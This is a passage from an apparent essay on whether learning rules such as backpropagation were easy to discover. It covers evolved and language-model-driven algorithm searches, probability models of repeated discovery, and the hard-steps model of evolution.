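The experiment used 1,000 processes, each on its own processor core, and searches in the paper generally ran for five days. When the data came from a single teacher, the evolved program contained that teacher's weights in its code. With many teachers, as many as 100 in some processes, hard-coding the weights was no longer possible, and a learning procedure evolved instead. Real and colleagues describe one successful experiment, so the success rate is unknown.

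The evolved procedure matches standard backpropagation for one set of weights and approximates it for the other. For the weights leading into the hidden units, which are the harder case, it multiplies the error by the later weight, the slope of the hidden unit and the input, exactly as backpropagation does. For the weights leading out, the correct update is the delta rule, which makes the change proportional to the hidden unit's output, but the program uses only whether the unit is on. With an error of 0.1 and a hidden output of 3, the weight should change by 0.3 times the learning rate, and the program changes it by 0.1 times the learning rate. The direction is still right, so the network learns.

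The short list of operations also included the only derivative the search needed. The hidden units were rectified units, whose slope is always 1 or 0, and one of the eight learning operations turns positive numbers into 1 and all others into 0. The search therefore never had to work out a derivative. There were still many possible programs, since nine instructions drawn from eight operations can be arranged in 134 million ways, even before deciding which numbers each instruction reads and where it puts the result.

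### Random search and partial success

Real and colleagues measured how rare good programs are by generating programs at random. On simple linear data, only about one in 10 million did better than a hand-designed program using gradient descent, even though the programs were again built from only the necessary operations. Evolution was five times as efficient as random generation. Good programs for other trivial tasks were as rare as one in 10¹².

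Real and colleagues reached a top speed of about 10,000 programs tested per second on each core. At that speed, 1,000 cores would test 10⁷ programs a second. If one program in 10¹² works, random search would take an average of 10¹² ÷ 10⁷ = 100,000 seconds, or about 28 hours, to find one. If working programs were a thousand times rarer, the search would take a thousand times longer.

| One program works in every | Average time for random search |
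|---|---|
| 10⁷ | 1 second |
| 10¹² | 28 hours |
| 10¹⁵ | 3 years |
| 10¹⁸ | 3,200 years |

Random search found no program that could learn from the teacher networks' data. Evolution succeeded because a partly correct program often predicts a little better than a useless one, and its descendants can keep the correct part while the rest changes. Finding a learning rule for small networks built from these operations was therefore more like setting Moravec's grouped switches than opening his combination lock.

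### A broader search

In another set of experiments, Real and colleagues removed most of the restrictions. This time the programs started empty and could vary in length, and the predicting and learning parts could each use any of 58 operations. Each task was to distinguish two kinds of small image, such as two handwritten digits. Each experiment ran on 10,000 cores for five days, equivalent to about 137 years on a single core. In 13 of 20 experiments, the resulting program beat a hand-designed two-layer network on new pairs of image types. The best one, after tuning, classified 84.1% of full-size test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for the two-layer network and 77.7% for a linear model.

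The best program multiplied the inputs together in pairs and added up the weighted products. It changed each weight in proportion to the error times that weight's product, which is essentially the delta rule with products as inputs. The program had no hidden units to backpropagate through, but products can show whether two inputs match, much like the psychologists' extra cue for combinations, so it could do some of what hidden units do. It also scaled its weight changes to a standard size, added noise to the inputs, and made its final predictions with the sum of all its past weights.

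A fairly open search found the delta rule, while the search that found backpropagation had been closely tailored to it. This is good evidence that people did not need a shared education to find the delta rule. The evidence that they didn't need one to find backpropagation is much weaker, though this doesn't show that a broad search could never find it. Real and colleagues note that their system made deep networks awkward to build, because each layer had to be discovered separately.

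Some searches were repeated 30 times, starting from a working two-layer network. When training was short, all 30 searches invented a learning rate that shrinks during training, a standard technique. When training was ten times as long, only three did. Separate searches can thus find the same solution very reliably if the task strongly rewards it, even when it is of little use elsewhere.

### Rules for learning from rewards

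In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns from rewards, such as points in a game, without being told the correct action. Temporal-difference learning is one of the main methods, and Sutton and Barto used a version of it to model conditioning. Temporal-difference learning resembles the delta rule, but its target is the reward just received plus a slightly reduced prediction of the rewards still to come. If the agent predicted 5, received 1, and now predicts 6 more, reducing the new prediction by 10% gives a target of 1 + 5.4 = 6.4 and an error of 1.4.

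In *Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues (2021) found that a search starting from random formulas rediscovered this method. The search used 300 processors for about 72 hours and tested about 20,000 formulas. A single AutoML-Zero core could test that many programs in ten seconds, although each AutoML-Zero program was far quicker to test. Such a small search could succeed because Co-Reyes and colleagues supplied a network that predicts the value of each action, gradient descent to train it, and the reward, the next situation and the reduction factor as separate inputs. The search had to discover how to combine them. When it started from a known method instead, it found new rules that performed better.

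*Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* described a learned rule in 2020 that developed its own kind of prediction to replace the usual estimates of future reward. But *Discovered Policy Optimisation* reported in 2022 that searches that began with very few built-in assumptions had not yet outperformed rules designed by people.

In *DiscoRL*, Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) represented the learning rule as a neural network with random starting weights. Hundreds of agents used this rule while playing 57 Atari games, and an outer search adjusted the rule's weights to improve the agents' performance. The resulting rule matched or beat the best existing ones on several difficult benchmarks and also worked in games not used in the search. The agents' predictions had no fixed meaning at first, but they came to indicate upcoming events such as large rewards, and how undecided the agent would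 soon be about what to do.

DiscoRL is evidence that there are many workable rules for learning from rewards, including some that people had missed after decades of work. The search did not simply reproduce a rule that people had already written down. It also did not rediscover backpropagation, because it already relied on gradients to change both the agents' weights and the learning rule itself.

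### Language models as searchers

In 2026 several groups had language models propose the changes that earlier searches had made at random. *RLDiscover* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) started from working versions of three standard reinforcement learning methods, SAC, PPO and DQN. A language model rewrote parts of the code, such as how the agent explores or measures its prediction errors. The search tested most versions briefly and fully trained only a few finalists. In the measured runs, each search took about 87 hours of computing on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated 1,330 hours to train all 230 candidates fully.

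Performance improved in all 26 combinations of method and task. In 24 of them, the best program had replaced squared error with what statisticians call a robust loss. With squared error, an error ten times as large has ten times the effect on the weights. A robust loss limits the effect of large errors, which in reinforcement learning often come from mistakes in the agent's own predictions. Robust losses appeared in 16 of 17 winning programs for SAC, all five for PPO and three of four for DQN.

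Li and colleagues describe the searches as independent, but every search used a language model to edit working code. The statistician Peter Huber published the best-known robust loss in 1964, and the creators of DQN limited large errors in much the same way in 2015, so the idea was almost certainly in the model's training data. Its recurrence suggests that robust losses help, because the searches would have discarded candidates that did not, but it shows little about how easily anyone could have invented them.

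In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026) tried to force originality by banning several standard mechanisms, including temporal-difference errors. They ran GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Opus twice each. Each run lasted ten generations, and each generation took about 30 hours on four graphics processors. The two best rules, both from GPT-5.2, train the agent by planning a few steps ahead with a learned model of its surroundings. They did better than the standard methods on two control tasks, but much worse than the best of them on two simulated running tasks. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that the rules recombine existing mechanisms; the models could still use any that weren't banned.

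A language model trained on the literature can't independently rediscover a rule described in it. It may reproduce backpropagation word for word, reconstruct it from fragments, or derive it with some help from memorized text, and the final answer can look the same in all three cases. Even reasoning that seems original may follow a textbook's order of steps.

### Models that have forgotten the answer, or never read it

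Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tried to erase small language models' knowledge of 20 classic computer science algorithms, such as Dijkstra's method for finding shortest paths. They trained the models to stop producing information about each algorithm, then gave them programming problems that called for it. The models had 128 attempts per algorithm at each level of help.

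Without hints, the three models together recovered 11 of the 20 algorithms, and these tended to rest on simple ideas. With step-by-step hints, two of the models solved problems for all 20, so they had kept much of their ability to program. In a separate test without erasure, preventing models from writing an algorithm's name lowered their success rate by 23 percentage points on average. The names seem to have helped them retrieve solutions from memory.

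The successes may still be partly due to memory. After the erasure, one model still showed knowledge of Dijkstra's algorithm in 28% of checks, and it recovered that algorithm in more than half of its attempts. The models may have failed partly because they were small, with only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and far weaker than the leading models of 2026. None of the 20 algorithms was a learning rule.

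A cleaner test would use a model trained only on text older than the discovery. The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks* describes one candidate, talkie, whose developers want to know whether such models can anticipate later discoveries. Talkie's training text ends almost 30 years before the delta rule and several years before Kaczmarz published his method for solving equations. The text could still include gradient descent, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy described in 1847.

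Keeping later knowledge out of a model trained on historical text is difficult. Futurism's *New AI Trained Only on Pre-1930 Data* reports that the model, talkie, had learned that Franklin Roosevelt was president from 1933. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) checks for such leaks by asking models about 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025 and counting correct answers about events after each model's cutoff. A test of whether a model can rediscover learning rules would need a similar check for later mathematics and engineering.

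The writer Robin Sloan asked talkie whether electric circuits might correspond to George Boole's logic, a connection that Claude Shannon made famous in the late 1930s. Its answer was no. Sloan says this wasn't a fair test, because talkie has no training in reasoning at length. Nobody appears to have published a test of whether a model like this can find a learning rule.

Even if a language model trained on text that omitted the rule found it, the model would have learned calculus from the same books as many of the human discoverers. The result would rule out copying, but it would not show that someone with a different education could find the rule. The wording of the question would also matter, because asking how to adjust a machine's weights to reduce its error gives the model much of the formulation that took people so long to reach.

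### What carries over to natural evolution

Chalmers's experiment and AutoML-Zero are the most relevant to natural evolution, because their outer searches used mutation and selection without guidance from gradients or language models. They show that selection can find a learning rule without any knowledge of calculus, as long as imperfect rules are better than none. Like the human search, they could have failed, so Carter's selection effect does not apply to them.

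Chalmers also found that selection favors general learning when rules evolve on enough different tasks. Rules that evolved on a single task scored about 90% on it but only 53% on new tasks, barely better than chance. Once there were about ten tasks, the evolved rules did almost as well on new ones. Animals in varied surroundings may have faced a similar pressure, although Chalmers warned against applying such limited experiments directly to biology. His bit strings described only how weights change, whereas a real genome also shapes an animal's initial nervous system.

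These searches did not face the difficulty of building the parts. Chalmers gave every connection the correct answer, and a single mutation in AutoML-Zero could insert a working multiplication of two whole matrices. The programs also applied one rule uniformly and stored weights precisely, without needing food or growth to do so. The results are therefore compatible with the view that the hard part for evolution was building the rule out of cells.

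The measured rarity of good rules doesn't carry over either, because it depends on the coding. The delta rule made up about one in 1.5 million of Chalmers's strings. A fourth bit per coefficient, used for its size, would have allowed 15 values instead of seven and made the delta rule about one in 700 million. Nobody knows the corresponding figure for mutations in an animal with a simple nervous system, and no researcher chose the animal's genetic coding to put a good rule within reach.

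## What the counts and dates imply about difficulty

People independently discovered backpropagation three, five or 13 times, depending on how strictly one counts. Estimating difficulty from such a count requires knowing how many discoveries to expect if the rule is easy to find and how many if it is hard. A simple probability model gives both figures. Under this model, the counts strongly suggest that the rule was easy to find, but the model's assumptions often don't hold in the history of learning rules.

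### Discoveries as random arrivals

A Poisson process is a series of events that happen at random but at a steady average rate, such as calls reaching a switchboard. If one expects m events in a certain period, the chance of exactly k events is:

P(k) = mᵏe⁻ᵐ / k!

Here e is about 2.718, and k! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to k.

The historian Derek de Solla Price applied this formula to multiple discovery in 1963. He imagined a thousand blindfolded men each reaching for one of a thousand apples on a tree. The average is one man per apple, but by chance about 368 apples get no hand, 368 get one, 184 get two, 61 get three, and 19 get four or more. Lists of multiple discoveries fall off in a similar way, with many more pairs than triples.

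The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton later simulated several versions of the process, including some in which news of successes and failures spread. Every version produced the same pattern of pairs and triples, but the number of possible discoveries that nobody made varied between versions. A list of repeated discoveries is therefore weak evidence of how many others people missed.

The blog post *busses come in threes why do proofs come in twos* (2011) applies the model to a single mathematical theorem. It measures time from when researchers first think of the theorem, assumes any of them might prove it at any time, and counts each proof as an arrival. It also assumes they work in isolation, which was more realistic before email and when the Cold War kept mathematicians apart. The same model fits a learning rule if time is measured from when somebody states the problem the rule solves.

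### Two hypotheses over 15 years

Suppose someone in the field discovers a "hard" rule once every 100 years on average, and an "easy" rule once every five years. Over 15 years, the expected number of discoveries is 0.15 for the hard rule and three for the easy one. The chance of exactly two discoveries is 0.15² × e⁻⁰·¹⁵ ÷ 2, or about 1%, for the hard rule, and 3² × e⁻³ ÷ 2, or about 22%, for the easy one. Two discoveries are therefore about 23 times as likely for the easy rule as for the hard one.

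| Independent discoveries in 15 years | Chance if hard | Chance if easy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 86% | 5% | 17 to 1 for hard |
| 1 | 13% | 15% | 1.2 to 1 for easy |
| 2 | 0.97% | 22% | 23 to 1 for easy |
| 3 | 0.048% | 22% | 460 to 1 for easy |
| 4 | 0.0018% | 17% | 9,300 to 1 for easy |

A single discovery hardly helps to decide whether a rule was easy or hard to discover, because one is slightly more than we would expect for a hard rule and slightly less than we would expect for an easy one. Each further discovery multiplies the odds that the rule was easy by 20, because easy rules are discovered at 20 times the rate of hard ones. Misjudging whether one discoverer was independent therefore changes those odds by a factor of 20.

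These ratios measure how far the evidence should shift an opinion, so the result also depends on the starting opinion. After two discoveries, someone who had thought "hard" ten times as likely as "easy" would think "easy" about twice as likely as "hard".

Clancy reviews studies that help choose a starting point. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said somebody had already beaten them to the result they were working on. If they were halfway through their projects on average, the risk of being beaten over a whole project was about 2.5%. In structural biology, where teams register each protein structure before publishing it, more than one team had worked out 2.9% of the structures. For projects that take a year, a risk of 2 to 3% means an independent discovery every 30 to 50 years. Clancy suggests the risk could be 10% a year for important ideas. The "hard" rule is thus somewhat harder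 to find than an ordinary research result, and the "easy" rule is easier to find than an important one.

The low count includes two discoveries of backpropagation in the 15 years from 1970 to 1985, by Linnainmaa and Rumelhart. Adding Werbos and LeCun makes four, and the high count is nine. Nine discoveries would favor "easy" by about 30 billion to one. No historical argument justifies that much confidence, so the model has probably left something out.

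The result also depends on the dates chosen, because starting the period with a discovery makes the rule look easier than it was. Suppose the period instead runs for 25 years, from 1961, when Hawkins's review clearly stated the hidden-unit problem, to 1986. The low count is still two, but the expected number of discoveries is now 0.25 for a hard rule and five for an easy one. The evidence for "easy" falls from 23:1 to about 3.5:1. If only one of the two discoveries was independent, the evidence favors "hard" by about 6:1, because the long stretch without a discovery outweighs the single discovery.

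One can also estimate the rate directly, without choosing two hypotheses in advance. For two discoveries in 25 years, the usual 95% range runs from about one per century to one every three and a half years, so it includes both the "hard" and "easy" rates.

All these rates are for a whole field, and a rule may be hard for any one researcher to find even if the field as a whole finds it easily. The search for a way to train hidden units took perhaps 300 person-years, and between one and six people succeeded. That is one success for every 50 to 300 person-years, which is longer than a working lifetime over most of that range.

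### When discoverers share a cause

The Poisson formula assumes that one discovery doesn't make another any more likely. This fails if some development helps everybody at once. Suppose a rule is normally hard, but there is a 5% chance that cheap computers, or a newly popular way of stating the problem, make it easy for everyone for the whole 15 years. The chance of three discoveries is then:

0.95 × 0.048% + 0.05 × 22.4% = 1.2%

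If the rule was hard to find, the probability of this many discoveries was 0.048% without a shared cause. Allowing for a one in 20 chance of a shared cause lowers the evidence for "easy" over "hard" from 460 to 1 to about 19 to 1. More discoveries cannot raise it above 20 to 1, because a shared cause would explain any number of them as well as the "easy" hypothesis does. After four discoverers, a thirteenth would add almost nothing. If the chance of a shared cause were 50%, the evidence could never exceed 2 to 1.

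Merton thought such shared causes normally explain multiple discovery. If he was right, we cannot tell from the number of discoverers whether a rule was always easy to find or became easy when computers arrived. The difference matters a great deal to anyone reasoning about evolution, though hardly at all to an engineer who already has a computer.

Politics has sometimes separated scientists enough to show what they discover independently. During the First World War, according to one study that Clancy describes, citations to papers from enemy countries fell by 85%, and scientists on the two sides drifted toward different topics. After the Cold War, the mathematician Persi Diaconis got help from a Soviet colleague with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and nobody he knew in America could solve. Separated researchers evidently often do different work, so if Galushkin did derive backpropagation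 in Moscow, his discovery is stronger evidence than another one from California would be.

### Publication and unrecorded failures

Publishing a discovery can keep the number of independent discoverers from growing, because people who have read about it can no longer make it independently. The historian John Hedley Brooke recounts Merton's argument that most discoveries with a single discoverer had rivals who arrived too late. Merton's evidence was how much scientists worry about priority, which makes sense only if they expect competitors.

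If everyone in a field reads about a discovery within a year, the chance that a second person finds the "easy" rule during that year is only 18%, so about four in five easy rules would have a single discoverer. A single discoverer is therefore weak evidence that a rule was hard to find in a field where news spreads quickly.

News of backpropagation spread slowly, so the number of independent discoveries partly reflects how poorly the fields involved communicated. Another rule might be just as easy to discover but be credited to only one person because it was published right away in a widely read journal.

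Publication does not always prevent rediscovery, and inventors apparently often repeat work they could have looked up. Clancy reports that when the US patent office began publishing applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted a patent, later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by only 5 to 15%.

A list of learning rules includes only rules that somebody found, which biases the count toward "easy." To correct for this, we should compare only rules with at least one discoverer. A hard rule has a 14% chance of being discovered at least once in 15 years, compared with 95% for an easy one. Dividing the chances in the earlier table by these figures makes the evidence for "easy" about seven times weaker.

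The table compares the two corrections. Each number is the strength of the evidence for "easy," and a number below 1 favors "hard."

| Independent discoveries in 15 years | Basic model | With a 5% chance of a shared cause | Comparing only rules that somebody found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 23 | 11 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 460 | 19 | 68 |
| 5 | 185,000 | 20 | 27,000 |

The correction for unrecorded failures is probably too large for backpropagation. Researchers had stated the hidden-unit problem long before they solved it, and if nobody had solved it, they would still list it as open. The full correction better suits a rule that nobody was looking for, since nobody would notice its absence.

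### Other learning rules

People who write about multiple discovery tend to choose examples with many discoverers. Suppose 19 of 20 learning rules are hard to discover and one is easy. The easy one will usually have the most discoverers. Someone who studies only that rule could correctly conclude that it was easy to discover, then wrongly assume that most learning rules are.

Fame also raises the count. Once backpropagation became important, people searched old theses and Soviet books for precursors, which they rarely do for an obscure rule. Important problems also attract more researchers to begin with. In the structural biology data that Clancy describes, the most popular group of related proteins received almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

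A handful of other learning rules, chosen to include both kinds, shows that not every useful rule has several discoverers.

| Rule | How the weights change | Discoverers |
|---|---|---|
| Associative memory | Each weight rises in proportion to the product of the activities at its two ends | James Anderson, Teuvo Kohonen and Kaoru Nakano, separately in 1972 |
| Competitive learning | Only the unit that responds most strongly learns, by moving its weights toward the input | James MacQueen (1967), Christoph von der Malsburg (1973), Stephen Grossberg (1976), Rumelhart and David Zipser (1985) |
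| Real-time recurrent learning | Gradient descent in a network that feeds its outputs back into itself, carrying derivatives forward in time | Tony Robinson and Frank Fallside (1987), Williams and Zipser (1989) |
| BCM rule | A weight rises when the receiving cell's activity is above a threshold and falls when it is below; the threshold follows the cell's average activity | Elie Bienenstock, Leon Cooper and Paul Munro (1982) |
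| Wake-sleep algorithm | One set of connections recognizes patterns, another generates them, and each set trains the other in turn | Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal (1995) |

The most striking repetition is the associative memory, three versions of which appeared in one year, from the United States, Finland and Japan. They have an obvious shared cause, since Hebb had suggested the idea behind them in 1949 and the simplest way to write it as an equation is to multiply the activities of the two connected neurons.

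Several discoverers of competitive learning knew of earlier ones, so the four dates in the table are not four independent discoveries. MacQueen's discovery is the most interesting because he was sorting data into groups and had no network in mind. His method, k-means, moves the nearest group's average toward each new data point, which is the same operation as moving the winning unit's weights toward the input. As with the delta rule and the Rescorla-Wagner model, people with different aims arrived at the same formula.

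Real-time recurrent learning follows fairly directly from the decision to use gradient descent on a network with feedback. Both groups in the table made that decision soon after the 1986 *Nature* paper popularized gradient descent. Control engineers had used much the same calculation in the 1960s.

The BCM rule and the wake-sleep algorithm each appear to have been discovered only once. Both are more complicated than the rules that were discovered repeatedly, and both required several choices that someone else might have made differently. They also appeared in widely read journals, so other researchers may have read about them before they could discover them independently. Five handpicked rules aren't enough to show which explanation is right or what share of learning rules is easy to discover. They do suggest that repeated discovery is most common where a short formula follows from an idea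 that many people already have.

### The step already taken and the steps ahead

Finding backpropagation can no longer hold up AI, regardless of how often or when it was discovered, because everyone can copy a single discovery. Engineers today would be no worse off if Rumelhart had found the rule by a one-in-a-million stroke of luck and nobody else had come close. The same is true of every other method engineers already have.

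Repeated discovery matters more for steps that engineers have not yet taken, such as finding a rule that learns from as few examples as a rat does, if AI turns out to need one. It is evidence about those steps only to the extent that they resemble earlier ones. Backpropagation had three features that helped people find it. The goal was to reduce a single number, the error. Anyone could check a candidate formula by changing a weight slightly and seeing whether the error changed as predicted. And the mathematics already existed in a neighboring field. Several people may well independently solve an open problem with these features within a decade or two.

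Clancy argues that discoveries are most fragile when they turn out to be important but did not look promising beforehand. Few people look for them, so if one gives up, the next may not come along for a long time. Backpropagation partly fits this description. Many people wanted to train hidden units, but few thought gradient descent would do it, so Werbos had little competition.

More researchers should find a rule faster, but probably not in proportion to their number. If the time did fall in proportion, a rule that takes 100 person-years to find would take 200 researchers six months and 10,000 researchers less than four days. That is unrealistic if they all share a wrong assumption, as the groups that used threshold units did.

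Repeated discovery modestly supports the premise about engineers' skill in the evolutionary argument for AI. But Shulman and Bostrom point out that with enough confidence in engineers, the argument would no longer need evolution, since clever engineers could solve even problems that were far too hard for blind search. Repeated discovery can therefore strengthen the argument only if it shows that engineers are skilled, but not so skilled that the evidence from evolution becomes unnecessary.

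### From engineers to cells

Any conclusion about evolution depends on how closely difficulty for engineers tracks difficulty for evolution. Suppose someone thinks evolution has a 60% chance of readily finding a learning rule if the rule is easy for engineers to find, and a 40% chance if it is hard for them. If they start out thinking the rule is equally likely to be easy or hard for engineers, their estimate for evolution is 50%. Two independent discoveries, which favor "easy for engineers" by 23 to 1, raise that estimate to 59%. A third raises it to just under 60%, and more discoveries cannot raise it above 60%.

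The numbers are made up, but any such estimate has a ceiling, which only evidence about the link between researchers' search and biological evolution's search can raise. Experiments with simulated evolution provide some evidence, because mutation and selection found the delta rule without calculus. But the simulated programs already had reliable arithmetic and memory, which biological evolution had to build out of cells.

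Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, propose a way of identifying which evolutionary steps are hard for reasons of this kind. Their main example is the genetic code. Genes are useless without molecules to translate them into proteins, but those molecules are themselves made according to instructions in the genes. Neither half works without the other, so evolution had to get both working at about the same time. Prokopenko and colleagues call this an algorithmic bottleneck, and they require three things of one:

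- A set of symbols that stand for something else, as stretches of DNA stand for parts of proteins.
- Machinery that reads the symbols and acts on them.
- A loop in which the symbols help specify the machinery that reads them.

Prokopenko and colleagues argue that only the genetic code and human language clearly meet their definition of a difficult step. Learning in a simple nervous system probably does not, because a connection's strength affects behavior directly, without being interpreted as a symbol, and does not describe how to build the cells that use it. A half-working learning rule can also be useful, since an animal that learns badly may still do better than one that does not learn. On this theory, the first learning rule was less of an obstacle than the genetic code. But Prokopenko and colleagues present the theory as a conjecture and allow that steps outside their definition could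 be difficult for other reasons.

### Whether the selection effect applies to engineers

The selection effect makes our own evolution poor evidence that intelligence evolves easily. Shulman and Bostrom show that this problem doesn't affect innovations that observers didn't need in order to exist. Suppose we think it equally likely that echolocation, which bats use to navigate by sound, evolves on 1% or on 100% of planets with intelligent observers. Humans would exist either way, so finding echolocation on Earth makes the second hypothesis 100 times as likely as the first.

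Humans would still exist without backpropagation, just as they would without echolocation, so the same calculation applies. Our success favors the hypothesis that 100% of civilizations with computers find the rule within 50 years over the hypothesis that 1% do, again by 100 to 1.

However, the conclusion applies only to civilizations with computers. Shulman and Bostrom say that innovations like echolocation must be easy "given background conditions," and those conditions include everything that observers needed in order to exist. For backpropagation, they include a human brain. If the brain's way of learning took extraordinary luck to evolve, every inventor benefited from that luck. The selection effect doesn't apply to the engineers' success, but we can't infer from that success how hard it was for brains like theirs to evolve.

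Selection bias also affects this evidence, because few people would ask how easy backpropagation was to discover if nobody had discovered it. Historians can at least partly correct for this by looking at problems that people stated and failed to solve.

Some researchers doubt that the selection effect makes our own evolution uninformative. *Implications of the Pessimistic Lower Limit on the Drake Equation* (2026) summarizes recent work by Daniel Whitmire on Carter's reasoning about the origin of life. Carter set the chance of finding life in our past at 1, whether or not life starts easily. Whitmire replies that this treats the evidence as already known. He argues that we should ask how likely life on Earth was before it appeared, and that it was more likely if life starts easily.

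If Whitmire is right, a single origin of learning would also be evidence that learning evolves easily. But philosophers disagree about how to handle evidence that one could not have failed to observe, and Whitmire's reply comes close to assuming the answer. The evidence from the engineers' success does not depend on settling this dispute.

### Whether evolution had hard steps at all

Asking whether learning was a hard step assumes that there were hard steps. Mills and colleagues, whose paper appeared in its final form in 2025, propose that there may have been none. They argue in part that an innovation that seems to have evolved only once need not have been improbable. They offer two other explanations for why it might seem so, and both have close parallels in the history of discovery.

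The first successful lineage may have prevented others from following. For example, once some bacteria could produce oxygen by photosynthesis, they may have outcompeted any others that were beginning to develop the ability. This would keep the count low, just as a published paper does when it stops other people from making the same discovery independently.

Other lineages may also have evolved the innovation and then died out, just as obscure inventors may have left no record. Plants and most algae carry out photosynthesis in structures descended from captured bacteria. Biologists long thought this capture had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had acquired similar structures separately, some 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, compared with more than half a million species of plants and algae on the other branch. If *Paulinella*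 had died out a billion years ago, biologists would probably never have discovered it.

Mills and colleagues attribute the late arrival of humans to the slow rise of oxygen. People cannot live permanently where the air has less than about half of today's oxygen, and the air has reliably held that much for only about the last 400 million years, or about 9% of Earth's history.

Hanson replied in *Life Without Hard Steps?*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias. He granted that any one of the major innovations could have been waiting for the right conditions, but objected that this leaves two facts unexplained. First, the innovations are spaced fairly evenly through the Earth's history, with gaps similar to the time left before the planet becomes uninhabitable, as the hard-steps model predicts. Second, we see no sign of other civilizations, which is strange if nothing about our evolution was unlikely.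 Hanson argued that without hard steps, there must be some other great obstacle, perhaps one still ahead of us.

The argument from even spacing is weaker than it looks. Mills and colleagues calculate that the gaps between the five most popular candidate hard steps average 0.84 billion years and differ by a factor of no more than two or three. But people who propose hard steps often require candidates to be evenly spaced, so the evenness partly reflects how they chose them. Counting only learning rules with many discoverers creates the same kind of problem. The absence of visible civilizations is a better argument, although it shows at most that something is rare, not which step makes it rare.

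Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, takes a position between the two. He accepts that the environment caused long delays but thinks that some hard steps remain. In his version of the model, if a planet is habitable for a time T, evolution needs n hard steps, and the delays between them add up to D, then the last step comes on average at:

(nT + D) / (n + 1)

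Watson puts T at about 5.7 billion years and the arrival of humans at about 4.6 billion. With no delays, four hard steps fit best. With 1.5 billion years of delays, the predicted arrival is 4.3 billion years for two steps and 4.65 billion for three, so the best fit is two or three. One of these steps is the appearance of humans, and Watson's favored candidates for the others are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis and the complex cell.

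Astronomers may eventually be able to test these views. Many Earth-like planets that are old enough should have oxygen in their atmospheres if Mills and colleagues are right, but almost none should if Watson is. Watson warns that some chemical reactions produce oxygen without life, so finding methane as well would be more convincing, since the two gases do not last long together.

Learning is a small part of this debate. Mills and colleagues compare eight published lists of candidate hard steps. All eight include the origin of life and *Homo sapiens*, but only one includes animal intelligence. Both of Watson's older candidates came long before the first nervous systems. This is mild evidence that the origin of learning did not involve a hard step, but it mostly reflects what the people who compiled the lists thought worth including.

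A second origin of neurons would be stronger evidence. Watson rules out complex multicellular life as a hard step because it evolved several times, and something so improbable would be "unlikely in the extreme" to happen twice. In 2014 the neurobiologist Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued from the genome of a comb jelly, a transparent marine animal, that its ancestors had evolved neurons separately from those of other animals. Biologists still disagree about this. Even if Moroz is right, both lineages built on an older property, the electrical excitability of membranes, which microbes also use to sense and respond to their surroundings.
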